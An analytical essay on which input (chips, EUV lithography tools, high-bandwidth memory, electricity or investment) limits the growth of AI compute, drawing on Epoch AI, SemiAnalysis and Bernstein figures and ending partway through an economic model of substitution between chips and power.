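# Which Constraint on AI Scaling Binds First, and How the Constraints Interact

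## The inputs to AI compute and what it means for one to bind

AI compute is the computing power that companies use to train AI models and run them for users. It comes from accelerators, chips designed for the arithmetic AI needs, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Many thousands of accelerators work together in a data center, which needs land, buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity. Someone has to finance all of this before the first model is trained. Forecasters disagree about what will run short first. Some expect it to be electricity, and others expect it to be chip factories, investors' willingness to keep paying, or data worth training on.

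Compute is usually counted in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022, that would match a given set of chips at peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from the research institute Epoch AI, puts the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents by about the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled that year. The latest yearly growth rate in its *AI scaling*, from November 2026, is 2.6-fold. If the stock grew at that rate through the first half of 2026, it reached roughly 24 million by midyear.

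New capacity is measured separately from the stock. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the computing power of each quarter's chip sales has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. The rate was about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 met the demand created by ChatGPT. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July. An older Epoch AI figure, 3.3-fold a year since 2022, measures growth in the stock and includes the 2023 surge, so the difference between the two figures is not evidence of a slowdown. Quarterly figures also vary widely. By Epoch AI's count, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million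 H100-equivalents.

Companies keep buying compute because more of it has kept producing better models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, found that adding compute to a model's initial training still improves its capabilities, and that letting a model use more compute while working out an answer has brought especially large gains on hard problems in mathematics, software and science. Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Demand from paying users is now another reason to buy. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026, and the company said that a lack of compute had forced it to give up some customers, according to 卜 in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*, an article for a Chinese financial site.

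### One gigawatt, from wafer to training run

Builders measure large AI sites by the power they can draw, in gigawatts (billions of watts). The supply chain for a gigawatt of AI capacity begins at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes nearly all leading AI chips for the firms that design them. TSMC prints the chips' finest layers with EUV tools, lithography machines made only by ASML in the Netherlands. The analyst Dylan Patel, as reported by Longport, roughly estimates that each gigawatt requires 3.5 EUV tools, together worth about $1.2 billion.

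Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks down the manufacturing cost of one AI accelerator. Each B200 needs two large logic dies, which do the calculating and make up less than 15% of the total. A processed wafer costs about $17,000, and perhaps 60% of the dies on it work. Next to the dies sit stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which move data fast enough to keep the processor busy. The HBM is made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron and costs $2,900 per B200. TSMC then joins the processor and memory using CoWoS, its version of advanced packaging, which adds $1,100. If the finished package fails its test, the dies and memory inside are wasted. Nvidia's gross margin on the chip is about 80%, so a buyer pays roughly five times what it costs to make.

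The brokerage Bernstein estimated the costs of the later stages in October 2026, and the Chinese newswire Cailian Press (财联社) summarized the estimates in *海外研选* (2026). Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 is a rack of 72 GPUs that costs $7.52 million and draws 220 kilowatts. Such racks use about 78% of a site's power, and cooling and other equipment use the rest. A one-gigawatt site can therefore power 3,557 racks, or about 256,000 GPUs. The upper half of this table multiplies Bernstein's rack costs by 3,557.

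| Stage | Cost for a 1 GW site |
|---|---|
| GPUs, without their memory | $14.1 billion |
| HBM | $2.5 billion |
| Other memory and storage | $3.9 billion |
| Networking | $4.2 billion |
| Rest of the rack | $2.1 billion |
| Land and buildings | $4.5 billion |
| Electrical equipment | $3.2 billion |
| Cooling plant | $1.8 billion |
| Other mechanical and electrical work | $3.2 billion |
| Total | $39.5 billion |

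The total is uncertain. Bernstein's June estimate was about $47 billion, 卜 reported, and much of the drop since then comes from lower assumptions about memory prices and storage per rack. The cost per gigawatt also depends on whether one counts server power or the whole facility's power. Epoch AI gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, but closer to $30 billion per gigawatt for the whole facility, since some of the facility's power never reaches a server. Bloomberg Intelligence likewise estimates in a brief that a 1 GW site in Abilene, Texas, could cost more than $30 billion, according to IT之家's *彭博行业研究分析AI数据中心成本* (2026).

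The cost of a one-gigawatt site varies much less than the price of the systems inside it. One system of Google's TPU v7 costs $2.69 million, a little over a third of the price of a Rubin rack, but it draws so little power that a gigawatt can supply 9,783 of them, and the site still costs $39 billion. On Bernstein's figures in 财联社, sites using five different designs all cost between $34.6 billion and $39.5 billion, though they do not deliver equal amounts of computation for the money.

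Electricity is a modest part of the yearly cost of a running site. Bernstein estimates $1.3 billion a year for electricity, at a fairly high price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, and $6.6 billion a year for depreciation if the whole investment lasts six years. Epoch AI instead models 1 GW of computing equipment on grid power and estimates a total cost of $8.5 billion a year. Its inputs for price and usage imply that electricity accounts for about $0.6 billion of that, or 7%. The total depends heavily on how long the hardware stays useful, and rises to $13 billion a year if the equipment lasts only three years.

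The last stage is the training run. Suppose a developer gave the whole Rubin site to one run for 100 days and kept the chips at 30% of their peak 8-bit speed. At the cited rack speed, the run would use about 2 × 10²⁸ arithmetic operations (FLOP), and depreciation and electricity would cost about $2.2 billion. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the gigawatt run would be more than 40 times as large.

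### Binding constraints and shadow prices

An input is a binding constraint if a little more of it would raise total compute while every other input stays the same. Its shadow price is the additional compute from one more unit. An input that does not bind has a shadow price of zero, no matter how much its owner paid for it.

Take a developer with 1 GW of power and 500,000 chips, each of which needs 1.4 kilowatts with overheads. The chips use 0.7 GW. The power would support about 714,000 chips, so the number the developer can run is

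min(500,000 chips on hand, 714,000 chips the power allows) = 500,000.

Chips are the binding constraint here, because one more chip adds one chip's worth of compute, while one more megawatt adds nothing when 0.3 GW is already idle. After roughly 214,000 more chips arrive, power binds instead. Another chip would then add no compute because there would be no power to run it, while another megawatt would power about 714 more chips. This calculation assumes that chips and power are used in fixed proportions. Real developers have some room to substitute one for the other, which makes the switch more gradual but doesn't prevent it.

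### Binding for whom, where and when

A shortage can affect one training run, one company and the whole world differently. A run that needs all its chips in one place is limited by the capacity of a single site. The Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, which Epoch AI puts at roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, holds less than 5% of the world's stock as of the end of 2025. If that site's power and buildings were fully used, more chips elsewhere would not help a run confined to it. This limit has been loosening. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

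A company can get around a compute shortage by renting from others or outbidding them. The same list of record holders shows Anthropic as the current user of Colossus 1, a data center that belongs to SpaceXAI. Such a deal gives the tenant more compute but doesn't add to the world's total. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025, so there is plenty left to bid for. A company's binding constraint may therefore be its budget, or how quickly it can sign contracts, even while factories cannot keep up with overall demand.

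The world as a whole cannot rent more compute from someone else, so its supply of new accelerators depends on the scarcest input to making them. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) identifies high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as perhaps the scarcest in late 2025. If accelerators are made but sit in warehouses for lack of electricity, power has become the binding constraint.

Which input binds can also depend on the country. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has just 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI site, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. It runs on Huawei's own Ascend chips because US export controls restrict the company's access to TSMC. China should find electricity more easily than most countries, so chips are more likely to be the constraint there. In Britain, by contrast, 30 GW of AI demand would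 equal about 90% of the country's generating capacity, compared with 50% in France and 25% in Japan, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Britain could still host a few gigawatt sites, but near 30 GW it would run out of power however many chips it could buy.

This makes it risky to infer a global constraint from one country's figures. 财联社 reports that Bernstein expects AI equipment needing 35.5 GW to ship worldwide in 2026, while the United States adds about 18 GW of data center capacity. Bernstein attributes the gap partly to the delay between shipping and installation and partly to construction moving abroad, with American power problems contributing. The shipment figures may also be high. They include 27 GW for 2025 alone, whereas all the chips Epoch AI had tracked by about the end of that year would draw somewhat over 10 GW before overheads. Adding overheads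 narrows the difference but probably does not close it.

Which constraint binds also depends on the time horizon. If the developer with spare power in the earlier example is due to receive 400,000 more chips next year, its 900,000 chips would then need 1.26 GW, and power would bind. Extra power has a shadow price of zero today and a positive one next year, but the developer should order it now because new supply takes time to arrive. Similarly, chip output over one quarter depends largely on wafers that TSMC has already started. Over several years, memory makers can add factories and ASML can deliver more tools, so a component that binds this quarter may not bind in 2030.

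An input binds when a buyer cannot get more of it at the going price. If the buyer can get more, the limit is the buyer's budget, though people often call an input the bottleneck when it is only expensive. An input's share of the total cost does not show whether it binds. In the table above, electrical equipment costs $3.2 billion and the racks cost $26.8 billion, but without a working power supply all the racks stand idle and lose about $370 million a month in depreciation. A developer in that position would pay far more than the usual price to get connected sooner.

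A component can be a small share of a chip's cost and still be a bottleneck. Epoch AI estimates that logic dies stayed at 13–14% of the component cost of AI chips from early 2024 to late 2025, while memory rose from 52% to 63%. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* lists logic wafers, packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the three main bottlenecks, all in tight supply since 2023. In the strict sense, the three cannot all bind for a single chip design, because more packaging does not help without more memory to package. They can all bind across the industry, because different designs need them in different proportions.

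An input can take a long time to build without being the one that binds. A data center building takes far longer to finish than a chip, but it limits compute only if the chips are ready first. The developer with 0.3 GW to spare may have waited years for its grid connection, but it is now short of chips.

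## How fast the supply of each input can grow

Which input binds next depends on how fast the supply of each can grow. Lead time, the time from ordering an input to being able to use it, limits how soon supply can respond. Supply elasticity measures how strongly it responds, as the percentage rise in quantity supplied for a one percent rise in price over a stated period.

The elasticity depends heavily on the length of that period. Memory prices had roughly tripled by March 2026, a rise of 200%, according to Patel in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview about the chip supply chain. If memory makers respond by getting 10% more output from their existing plants within a year, the one-year elasticity is 10/200, or 0.05. If prices stay high and new plants double output within five years, the five-year elasticity is 100/200, or 0.5.

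Within one year, a supplier can do little except run its machines harder or shift capacity from one customer to another. In about two years it can fill existing buildings with new machines, and in three to five it can open new factories. According to Patel, when Google asked TSMC for more TPU chips in late 2025, TSMC could offer perhaps 5–10% more for 2026 and said it would work on supplying more in 2027.

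### Current lead times

The table below combines figures from Patel and from Epoch AI's September 2025 essay *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. The electricity figures come from *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026), which compares ways of powering American sites.

| Input | Lead time | Source |
|---|---|---|
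| Data center building | Under 1 year | Patel |
| | 1–2 years; 1–3 years above about 1 GW | Epoch AI |
| Grid interconnection | 2.5–5 years, depending on the state | Newkirk and colleagues |
| Transformers | Multi-year backlogs | Newkirk and colleagues |
| Gas turbines | 4–7 years; 3 at the fastest | Newkirk and colleagues |
| Solar with batteries | 2 years | Newkirk and colleagues |
| Packaging lines | Shorter than for chip plants | Patel |
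| New memory plant | 2 years | Patel |
| New tools in an existing chip plant | 2 years | Epoch AI |
| New chip plant | 2–3 years | Patel |
| | 4–5 years | Epoch AI |
| EUV tool | 1–1.5 years, as of 2025 | Epoch AI |

Patel's figure for chip plants covers construction, while Epoch AI's covers the time from investors committing to the plant to some point between the first chips and full production. Most of the difference is permits and other preparation. The two roughly agree on construction time, which Epoch AI puts at about 2.5 years for American plants built between 2010 and 2020 and about three years for TSMC's in Arizona. Patel's figure is probably the better guide for a plant that already has an approved site, and Epoch AI's for one that nobody has planned yet.

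Data center construction times vary by project. xAI finished its first Colossus site in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion, at more than 1.5 GW, was due to take four or five years. Developers build the biggest sites in phases, so the first halls can be running long before the last are finished.

For their grid figures, Newkirk and colleagues used the time new power plants took to connect between 2018 and 2023 as a stand-in for a data center's wait, which may be longer or shorter. For gas, they assume that the turbine takes 36 months to arrive and that the building work, which cannot start without it, takes about 12 more, for a total of about four years. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a very large power plant would take two to three years, which now looks optimistic for gas.

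The EUV figure is probably out of date too. By October 2026, ASML expected its planned supply for 2027 and 2028 to fall short of demand, and some customers wanted to place orders for 2029 and 2030, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). A chipmaker that orders an EUV machine now could easily wait more than 18 months.

A developer can order chips, a building and a power connection at the same time, so its project waits only for the slowest of them. In chipmaking the delays can add up, because a chipmaker cannot equip a new plant until ASML has expanded, and ASML cannot expand until its own suppliers have.

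### How many gigawatts the EUV tools allow

The number of EUV tools in the world limits the output of advanced chips, and Patel turned this into a limit on gigawatts. A gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin systems takes about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometer logic, 6,000 of 5-nanometer logic and 170,000 of memory. Each time an EUV tool prints one layer across a whole wafer counts as one pass. A 3-nanometer wafer needs about 20 passes, which makes 1.1 million, and the other wafers bring the total to about 2 million. One tool handles roughly 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

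75 wafers × 8,760 hours × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 passes a year

2,000,000 passes ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4 tools for each gigawatt a year

Patel rounds this up to 3.5 tools per gigawatt. He expects the world to have about 700 tools by the end of the decade, enough to make 200 GW of AI chips a year if they were used for nothing else.

The wafer count looks about right. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that about 109,000 wafers from N3, TSMC's 3-nanometer process family, would yield 0.7 million Rubin GPUs. At that rate, the 256,000 GPUs in Bernstein's one-gigawatt site would need about 40,000 wafers. Rubin racks also use N3 for their CPUs and networking chips, which could account for the other 15,000. This check is not independent, though, because Chiam, Xie and Wang work at SemiAnalysis, the research firm Patel founded.

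The number of EUV passes each memory wafer needs is harder to confirm. The total of 2 million requires about five passes per wafer. If the average were three passes, a gigawatt would need slightly under three tools, and 700 tools would allow about 240 GW.

The tools' speed matters more. Patel assumes 75 wafers an hour for simplicity but notes that the tools keep getting faster. ASML also sells upgrades for tools already in use. If the 425 or so tools that Patel expects from 2026 to 2030 processed an average of 50% more wafers than the old ones, the limit would rise to about 260 GW.

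Patel's forecast of ASML's output already looks too low. In March he expected about 70 tools in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 by the end of the decade, even if suppliers expanded very aggressively. In July ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at about 65 standard (low-NA) tools. It planned to add 30% for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028, which would bring capacity to about 85 and then 110. Xinhua reported that by October ASML was looking for ways to go beyond that. Rising demand did not raise output in 2026, but ASML may now reach in 2028 roughly the level Patel expected in 2030.

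If ASML keeps shipping 110 tools a year after 2028, the world would have 730 to 780 by the end of 2030, including the 250 to 300 that chipmakers already had. Tools shipped in 2030 would do little work that year, because ASML takes each one apart for shipping, and reassembling and testing it takes many months. Only 620 to 670 tools would have shipped by the end of 2029, enough for roughly 177 to 191 GW in 2030. Patel's 200 GW is therefore a reasonable round number, though it could be too low, mainly because tools could get faster.

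The least realistic assumption is that every tool serves AI, as Patel acknowledges. Phones, PCs and ordinary servers will still need advanced chips. If AI got 70% of the tools, the limit would be 140 GW. That still leaves a lot of room for growth, since Bernstein estimated 2026 shipments at 35.5 GW. Reaching 140 GW in 2030 would require growth of about 41% a year, and reaching 200 GW would require 54%. Compute could grow faster than either rate, since newer chips do more work per watt. OpenAI's Sam Altman has talked of adding a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would use about a quarter of the 200 GW.

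EUV tools are not the binding constraint in 2026. At Patel's ratio of about 3.5 tools per gigawatt, making the chips for 35.5 GW would take about 124 tools, at most half of those in use. Chipmakers are short of cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where the tools stand, so they would often have no room for another EUV tool delivered today. Patel expects the tools to become the binding constraint in 2028 or 2029.

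There are ways around an EUV shortage, but none is both quick and cheap. Intel has qualified ASML's newer High NA tools for some layers of its 18A process, which increases Intel's output, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product*. These tools are additional to those in ASML's low-NA plan, but they do not directly help TSMC. Memory makers hope to stack memory cells vertically by about 2030, which would yield far more memory per EUV pass.

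Chip designers could also go back to 7-nanometer plants, which can use older lithography tools. Patel thinks this could happen if compute becomes valuable enough, but the loss in performance would be much larger than the difference in arithmetic speed suggests. A large model runs across many chips, and moving data between chips is much slower than moving it within one. He estimates that Nvidia's Blackwell generation performs about 20 times better than its Hopper generation on two large Chinese models running at 100 tokens a second, although both are made on similar processes.

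### Taking capacity from phones and PCs

The fastest way to make more AI chips is to convert production lines that now make other products. Chiam and colleagues estimate that smartphones will use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. Shifting 5% of those to AI would produce about 100,000 more Rubin GPUs or 300,000 more of Google's TPU v7 chips. Shifting 25% would produce about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs, enough for 2.7 GW at Bernstein's count of GPUs per site. Even if phone makers gave up every N3 wafer, the gain would be only about 8 GW at Patel's figure of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, less than a quarter of Bernstein's estimate for 2026 shipments.

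The extra processors would also need packaging and memory. Packaging is the easier problem, because TSMC can send work to outside firms such as ASE and Amkor, and some chip designers are turning to Intel's competing technology.

Memory is harder to free up. Chiam and colleagues calculate that if shipments of consumer devices fell by 25%, the memory released would equal about 7% of the world's demand for DRAM, the ordinary working memory from which manufacturers also build HBM. Measured in bits, that is nearly 80% of this year's HBM demand. But a bit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as a bit of ordinary DRAM, and nearly four times as much with the new HBM4, so the same wafers would supply only 20–27% of HBM demand.

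A 25% fall is also well beyond what Chiam and colleagues expect. Their base case is a decline of 10–15%, and a 10% decline would free only about 3% of DRAM demand. They believe memory makers have already allowed for a fall of that size, so it would add little to planned supply. Patel, speaking for the same firm in the same month, projected a much steeper drop. He said smartphone sales might fall from 1.1 billion to 800 million in 2026 and to 500 or 600 million in 2027. He also noted that the cuts fall mostly on cheaper phones, so they free less memory than the sales figures suggest.

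Memory makers also need a financial reason to move wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM. Ordinary DRAM became so expensive in early 2026 that its profit margins approached or passed those on existing HBM contracts. Chiam and colleagues expect that buyers will have to pay more for HBM if they want that shift, probably in 2027 contracts.

Shifting existing chip capacity to AI can increase supply only until there is none left to shift. Nvidia is already the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix. SemiAnalysis expects AI to use 86% of N3 output in 2027, so taking the rest would raise AI's N3 supply by only 16%. Chipmakers also can't quickly convert a logic plant to memory, or a flash storage plant to DRAM, because each needs different machines. TSMC is getting slightly more output from its N3 lines by running them above their official capacity and moving some steps to other plants. Further growth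 will require new buildings and tools.

### Why suppliers hold back

Chip suppliers have been through many booms and busts, and they expand less than current prices seem to justify. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and built no new plants for three or four years. Patel says SemiAnalysis argued in 2024 that reasoning models, which write out long chains of working, would need far more memory. Prices took about a year to reflect this, and memory makers took another three to six months to start building. The plants take two years to build, so Patel expects little new space for tools before late 2027 or 2028. TSMC was also slow to increase its spending. The AI buildout began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital expenditure did not pass its earlier peak until 2025, according to Chiam and colleagues.

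This caution can be sensible even when demand turns out to be real. A memory maker that approves a plant today will sell nothing from it for two years, and must then keep it busy for many more. It should therefore base the decision on the prices it expects from 2028 onward, and a shortage that leads every manufacturer to build at once can end in a glut. TSMC follows similar reasoning when it allocates wafers. Patel says TSMC prefers to give capacity to ordinary server processors before AI chips because it expects server processor sales to be steadier.

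The suppliers furthest from AI's customers have the least to gain from expanding. The EUV tools needed to make the chips for a gigawatt data center cost $1.2 billion, while Patel puts the finished data center at about $50 billion. ASML and its suppliers would be left with idle factories if AI demand fell short, but most of the value of extra tools would go to other companies if demand exceeded expectations, especially since ASML has not raised prices faster than it has improved the tools. Patel also describes forecasts shrinking as they pass down the supply chain, with Nvidia planning for a little less than an AI company knows it needs and some of Nvidia's suppliers planning for half.

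Buyers can take on some of the suppliers' risk. Patel thinks Nvidia won most of TSMC's N3 capacity partly by committing to non-cancellable orders before Google or Amazon did. The customers who now want to order EUV tools for 2029 and 2030 give ASML similar reassurance.

It is hard to tell how much of the limit on EUV tool production comes from caution and how much from physical difficulty. Each tool needs about 18 nearly perfect mirrors, and Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at the German optics company Zeiss work on them. He doubts that anyone could speed up mirror production quickly. But between March and October, ASML considerably raised its plans and its customers considerably raised their forecasts, which suggests that at least part of the limit came from unwillingness to build.

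### Whether longer lead times slow growth

Epoch AI's 2025 essay argues that growth in compute will slow because larger projects take longer. The returns are too uncertain to justify a thousandfold expansion at once, so investors will fund perhaps a tenfold one, see what the new models earn, and then decide whether to continue. Each round takes longer than the last. A company can rent a few thousand GPUs almost immediately and buy tens of thousands in about six months. A multibillion-dollar data center takes one to two years, and an investment of around $300 billion may require new chip plants, which take four to five years to build.

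Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and that stock of compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year. The trend would have produced a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Adjusting for longer lead times, Epoch AI moved the date to about 2035. This argument applies to a company's total compute, but Epoch AI thought training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two, because developers could devote a larger share of their chips to training.

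Much of that five-year delay depends on investors waiting for results. At 2.2-fold growth a year, a tenfold increase takes 2.9 years. If companies kept placing orders on that schedule but each tenfold step took a year longer to arrive than the last, the steps would arrive 3.9 years apart and growth would slow to about 1.8-fold a year. The trillion-dollar cluster would then slip by a little under two years. It would slip to 2035 only if the delays built up from one round to the next, as they would if investors held back each order until the previous round had paid off.

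In practice, the largest buyers commit money years in advance. Patel says that Google's $180 billion of capital expenditure for 2026 includes deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029 and construction of data centers for 2027. Epoch AI also gives reasons the delay could be shorter. Better benchmarks might let investors judge a model's value before it is deployed, and developers can apply for permits before they have funding or pay to shorten construction, as xAI's 122-day build suggests. In one place, its essay puts the added lead time at eight months per tenfold increase rather than a year, and it allows that the figure could be as low as four months.

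The slowdown has not shown up in the leading companies' spending so far. In November 2026 Epoch AI found that spending on compute was growing about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, both faster than the 2.2-fold trend in the essay. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Spending is an imperfect test, because some of it reflects higher rental prices and some buys capacity that other companies would have used. If the compute used by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew 3.5-fold a year while the world's stock grew 2.6-fold, their share would rise from about 25% to 100% in less than five years. Well before then, growth in their compute would have to slow toward the world's rate, which depends on how quickly chipmakers can open new plants.

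## Modelling the limit as separate ceilings or as a joint choice

Forecasters can turn supply figures into a limit on training runs in two ways. They can work out the largest run that each input would allow if nothing else were scarce, and take the smallest of these. Or they can model a developer that chooses all its inputs together and can pay more for a scarce input, substitute another or train for longer.

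### Epoch AI's four ceilings

In August 2024 Epoch AI used separate ceilings to estimate the largest training run possible by 2030. It assumed a run would last two to nine months and gave an 80% range for each limit. Data is counted in tokens, which are word fragments or their equivalent in images and video.

| Limit | Available to one run in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 1 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
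| Power across several US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

Latency is the time a step of the calculation takes to finish, however many chips share the work. A model learns from its data in batches, and each batch must pass through every layer of the network before the next can begin, so the delays add up. Epoch AI estimated that each layer takes at least 110 microseconds per batch. Making batches larger reduces the number needed, but beyond a certain size it adds little extra learning.

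The power ceiling came from several forecasts. US data centers had about 40 GW of capacity in 2024, and growth of 15% a year would take that to about 90 GW in 2030. Other computing would need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The largest AI company might control a third of this and put 80% of its share into one training run, or about 8 GW. That much power would have to come from several sites linked by fiber, and Epoch AI thought the power supply would limit the run before the links did.

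Power set the lowest ceiling, limiting the largest training run to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Chips came next, with a median ceiling of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Even the low end of the latency range was 15 times the power ceiling.

The power and chip ceilings are forecasts of what suppliers will offer, and a determined buyer might get more. Epoch AI assumed that power supply would grow no faster than utilities and analysts predicted. Yet it estimated that power for a training run in 2030 would cost only about 40% as much as the GPUs, and that suppliers could probably add 100 GW with three to five years' notice. The chip ceiling would rise about tenfold if TSMC gave all its most advanced capacity to AI.

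### What later evidence has changed

Chip supply has grown at a rate in the upper half of the range implied by Epoch AI's 2024 assumptions. Epoch AI assumed that GPU production would rise by 30–100% a year and that new chips would get 44% faster each year, so computing power would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. Actual sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

The assumed share of the world's compute that one run could use looks much less realistic. In the 2024 estimate, the largest run could use 16–40% of all AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, puts actual frontier runs at about 2.5% of installed capacity.

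But a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP may not need a larger share than that. It would take about 16 million H100-equivalents running for six months at 40% of peak speed. If the world's stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year from roughly 24 million in mid-2026, it will reach about 680 million by the start of 2030, and the run would use 2.4% of it. If growth slows to 1.8-fold a year, the run would use 8.5%. At either rate, there would probably be enough chips for the 2024 headline figure.

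Epoch AI expected the largest models of 2030 to use 1,000 times as much compute as the leading models of 2025, on clusters costing about $200 billion. A model with 1,000 times Grok 4's compute would use 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 2.5 times the 2024 figure.

The outlook for power has improved only a little. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need 6 GW. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the largest runs of 2030 will need 4–16 GW, and projects that American construction will support runs of around 10 GW. It concludes that energy will probably not stop compute from growing this decade. That seems reasonable for the middle of its range, but a 16 GW run would need more power than the projected construction could support.

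Estimates of run length have changed more. In 2024, Epoch AI expected training runs to lengthen by 20% a year and to be about three times as long by 2030. It now estimates that training time for frontier language models has grown by 40% a year since 2020, which would bring runs to about nine months by around 2027. Beyond that length, a developer would usually do better to start later. If training compute is growing fivefold a year and runs stop getting longer, compute growth would fall to about 3.6-fold a year unless developers added chips faster.

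### The lowest of several uncertain ceilings

Taking the lowest of several median estimates gives a result that is too high. Suppose four independent ceilings have the same median. Each has a 1 in 2 chance of turning out above it, so the chance that all four do is

½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/16.

The lowest ceiling therefore has a 15 in 16 chance of falling below the shared median. Its median is at about the 16th percentile of each ceiling's distribution. If each ceiling's range were as wide as Epoch AI's range for power across several sites, the lowest ceiling's median would be about one-sixth of the shared median.

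The problem is smaller if the ceilings are correlated, for example because one investment boom would raise all four. If the uncertainty is normally distributed and each pair of ceilings has a correlation of 0.5, the chance that all four exceed the median rises from 1 in 16 to 1 in 5. With perfect correlation the chance is 1 in 2, and the shared median is the correct estimate.

Epoch AI's four ceilings have different medians, which also makes the error smaller. The headline estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ is in the middle of the range for power across several sites, so it appears to be the lowest median. Treating the four published ranges as independent bell curves on a logarithmic scale gives about a 1 in 3 chance that every ceiling exceeds 2 × 10²⁹, and a median for the lowest ceiling of about 1 × 10²⁹, half the headline estimate. If the ceilings were positively correlated, that median would fall between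 1 × 10²⁹ and 2 × 10²⁹. A factor of two is small compared with the range for power, which spans a factor of 100.

Epoch AI included correlations in its simulation, such as 0.5 between growth in data center power and growth in GPU production. Another correlation seems to have the wrong sign. The published table lists +0.5 between run length and growth in power, but Epoch AI's stated reason is that developers short of power would train for longer, which implies a negative correlation. If the simulation used the positive value, its runs got longer when power was plentiful, and its power range is too wide.

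The minimum rule can also fail when applied to growth rates. A teaching calculator from Stanford takes the lowest of four yearly growth rates: 45% for chip production, 35% for networking, 28% for memory bandwidth and 15% for energy. This gives 15% yearly growth in compute supply, but the world's stock of compute grew about 160% in the latest year. A slow-growing input does not bind while there is spare supply, and each new generation of chips needs less energy for the same work. The calculator's notes include a warning that it treats linked inputs as independent.

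### Choosing the inputs together

The alternative is to model what a developer would actually do with its money. Let K be its chips and P its power, each measured by the compute it supports when the two are in their usual ratio. Let L be the length of the run and s the time until the site is ready. The developer chooses all four to

maximize F(K, P) × L

subject to

K × (price of chips) + P × (price of power) ≤ budget

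s + L ≤ deadline.

F is the compute the site delivers each month. Both prices rise as the developer buys more. The price of power, which here includes the cost of the building, also rises if the developer wants the site sooner.

In *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), an economic model of automation, the quantity supplied is proportional to the price raised to the power η, the supply elasticity. If η is 0.5, doubling the quantity takes a fourfold increase in price. If η is 0.05, it takes about a millionfold increase, which no buyer could pay. A fixed ceiling is the extreme case in which η is zero.

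Each constraint has a multiplier, or shadow price. The budget's multiplier is the compute gained from one more dollar, and the deadline's is the compute gained from one more day. If a utility refused to supply more than a set amount of power at any price, that limit would have a multiplier too.

When chips and power can partly replace each other, a developer gets the most compute from its budget if the last dollar spent on chips adds as much compute as the last dollar spent on power. Otherwise it could gain by moving money from one to the other. Under the best split, a little more of either input would still raise compute, so both constraints bind, and asking which input's cost is rising faster makes more sense than asking which binds first.

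How easily they replace each other is the elasticity of substitution, σ. If power becomes 1% more expensive relative to chips, a developer minimizing its costs will raise its ratio of chips to power by σ percent. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used a standard production function with a constant σ to study research compute and labor. For chips and power it would be

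F(K, P) = [a × Kʳ + (1 − a) × Pʳ]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

and a is a weight between 0 and 1. As σ approaches zero, r becomes a huge negative number. Suppose that chips are the scarcer input, so that P/K is greater than 1. Taking K outside the brackets gives

F = K × [a + (1 − a) × (P/K)ʳ]^(1/r).

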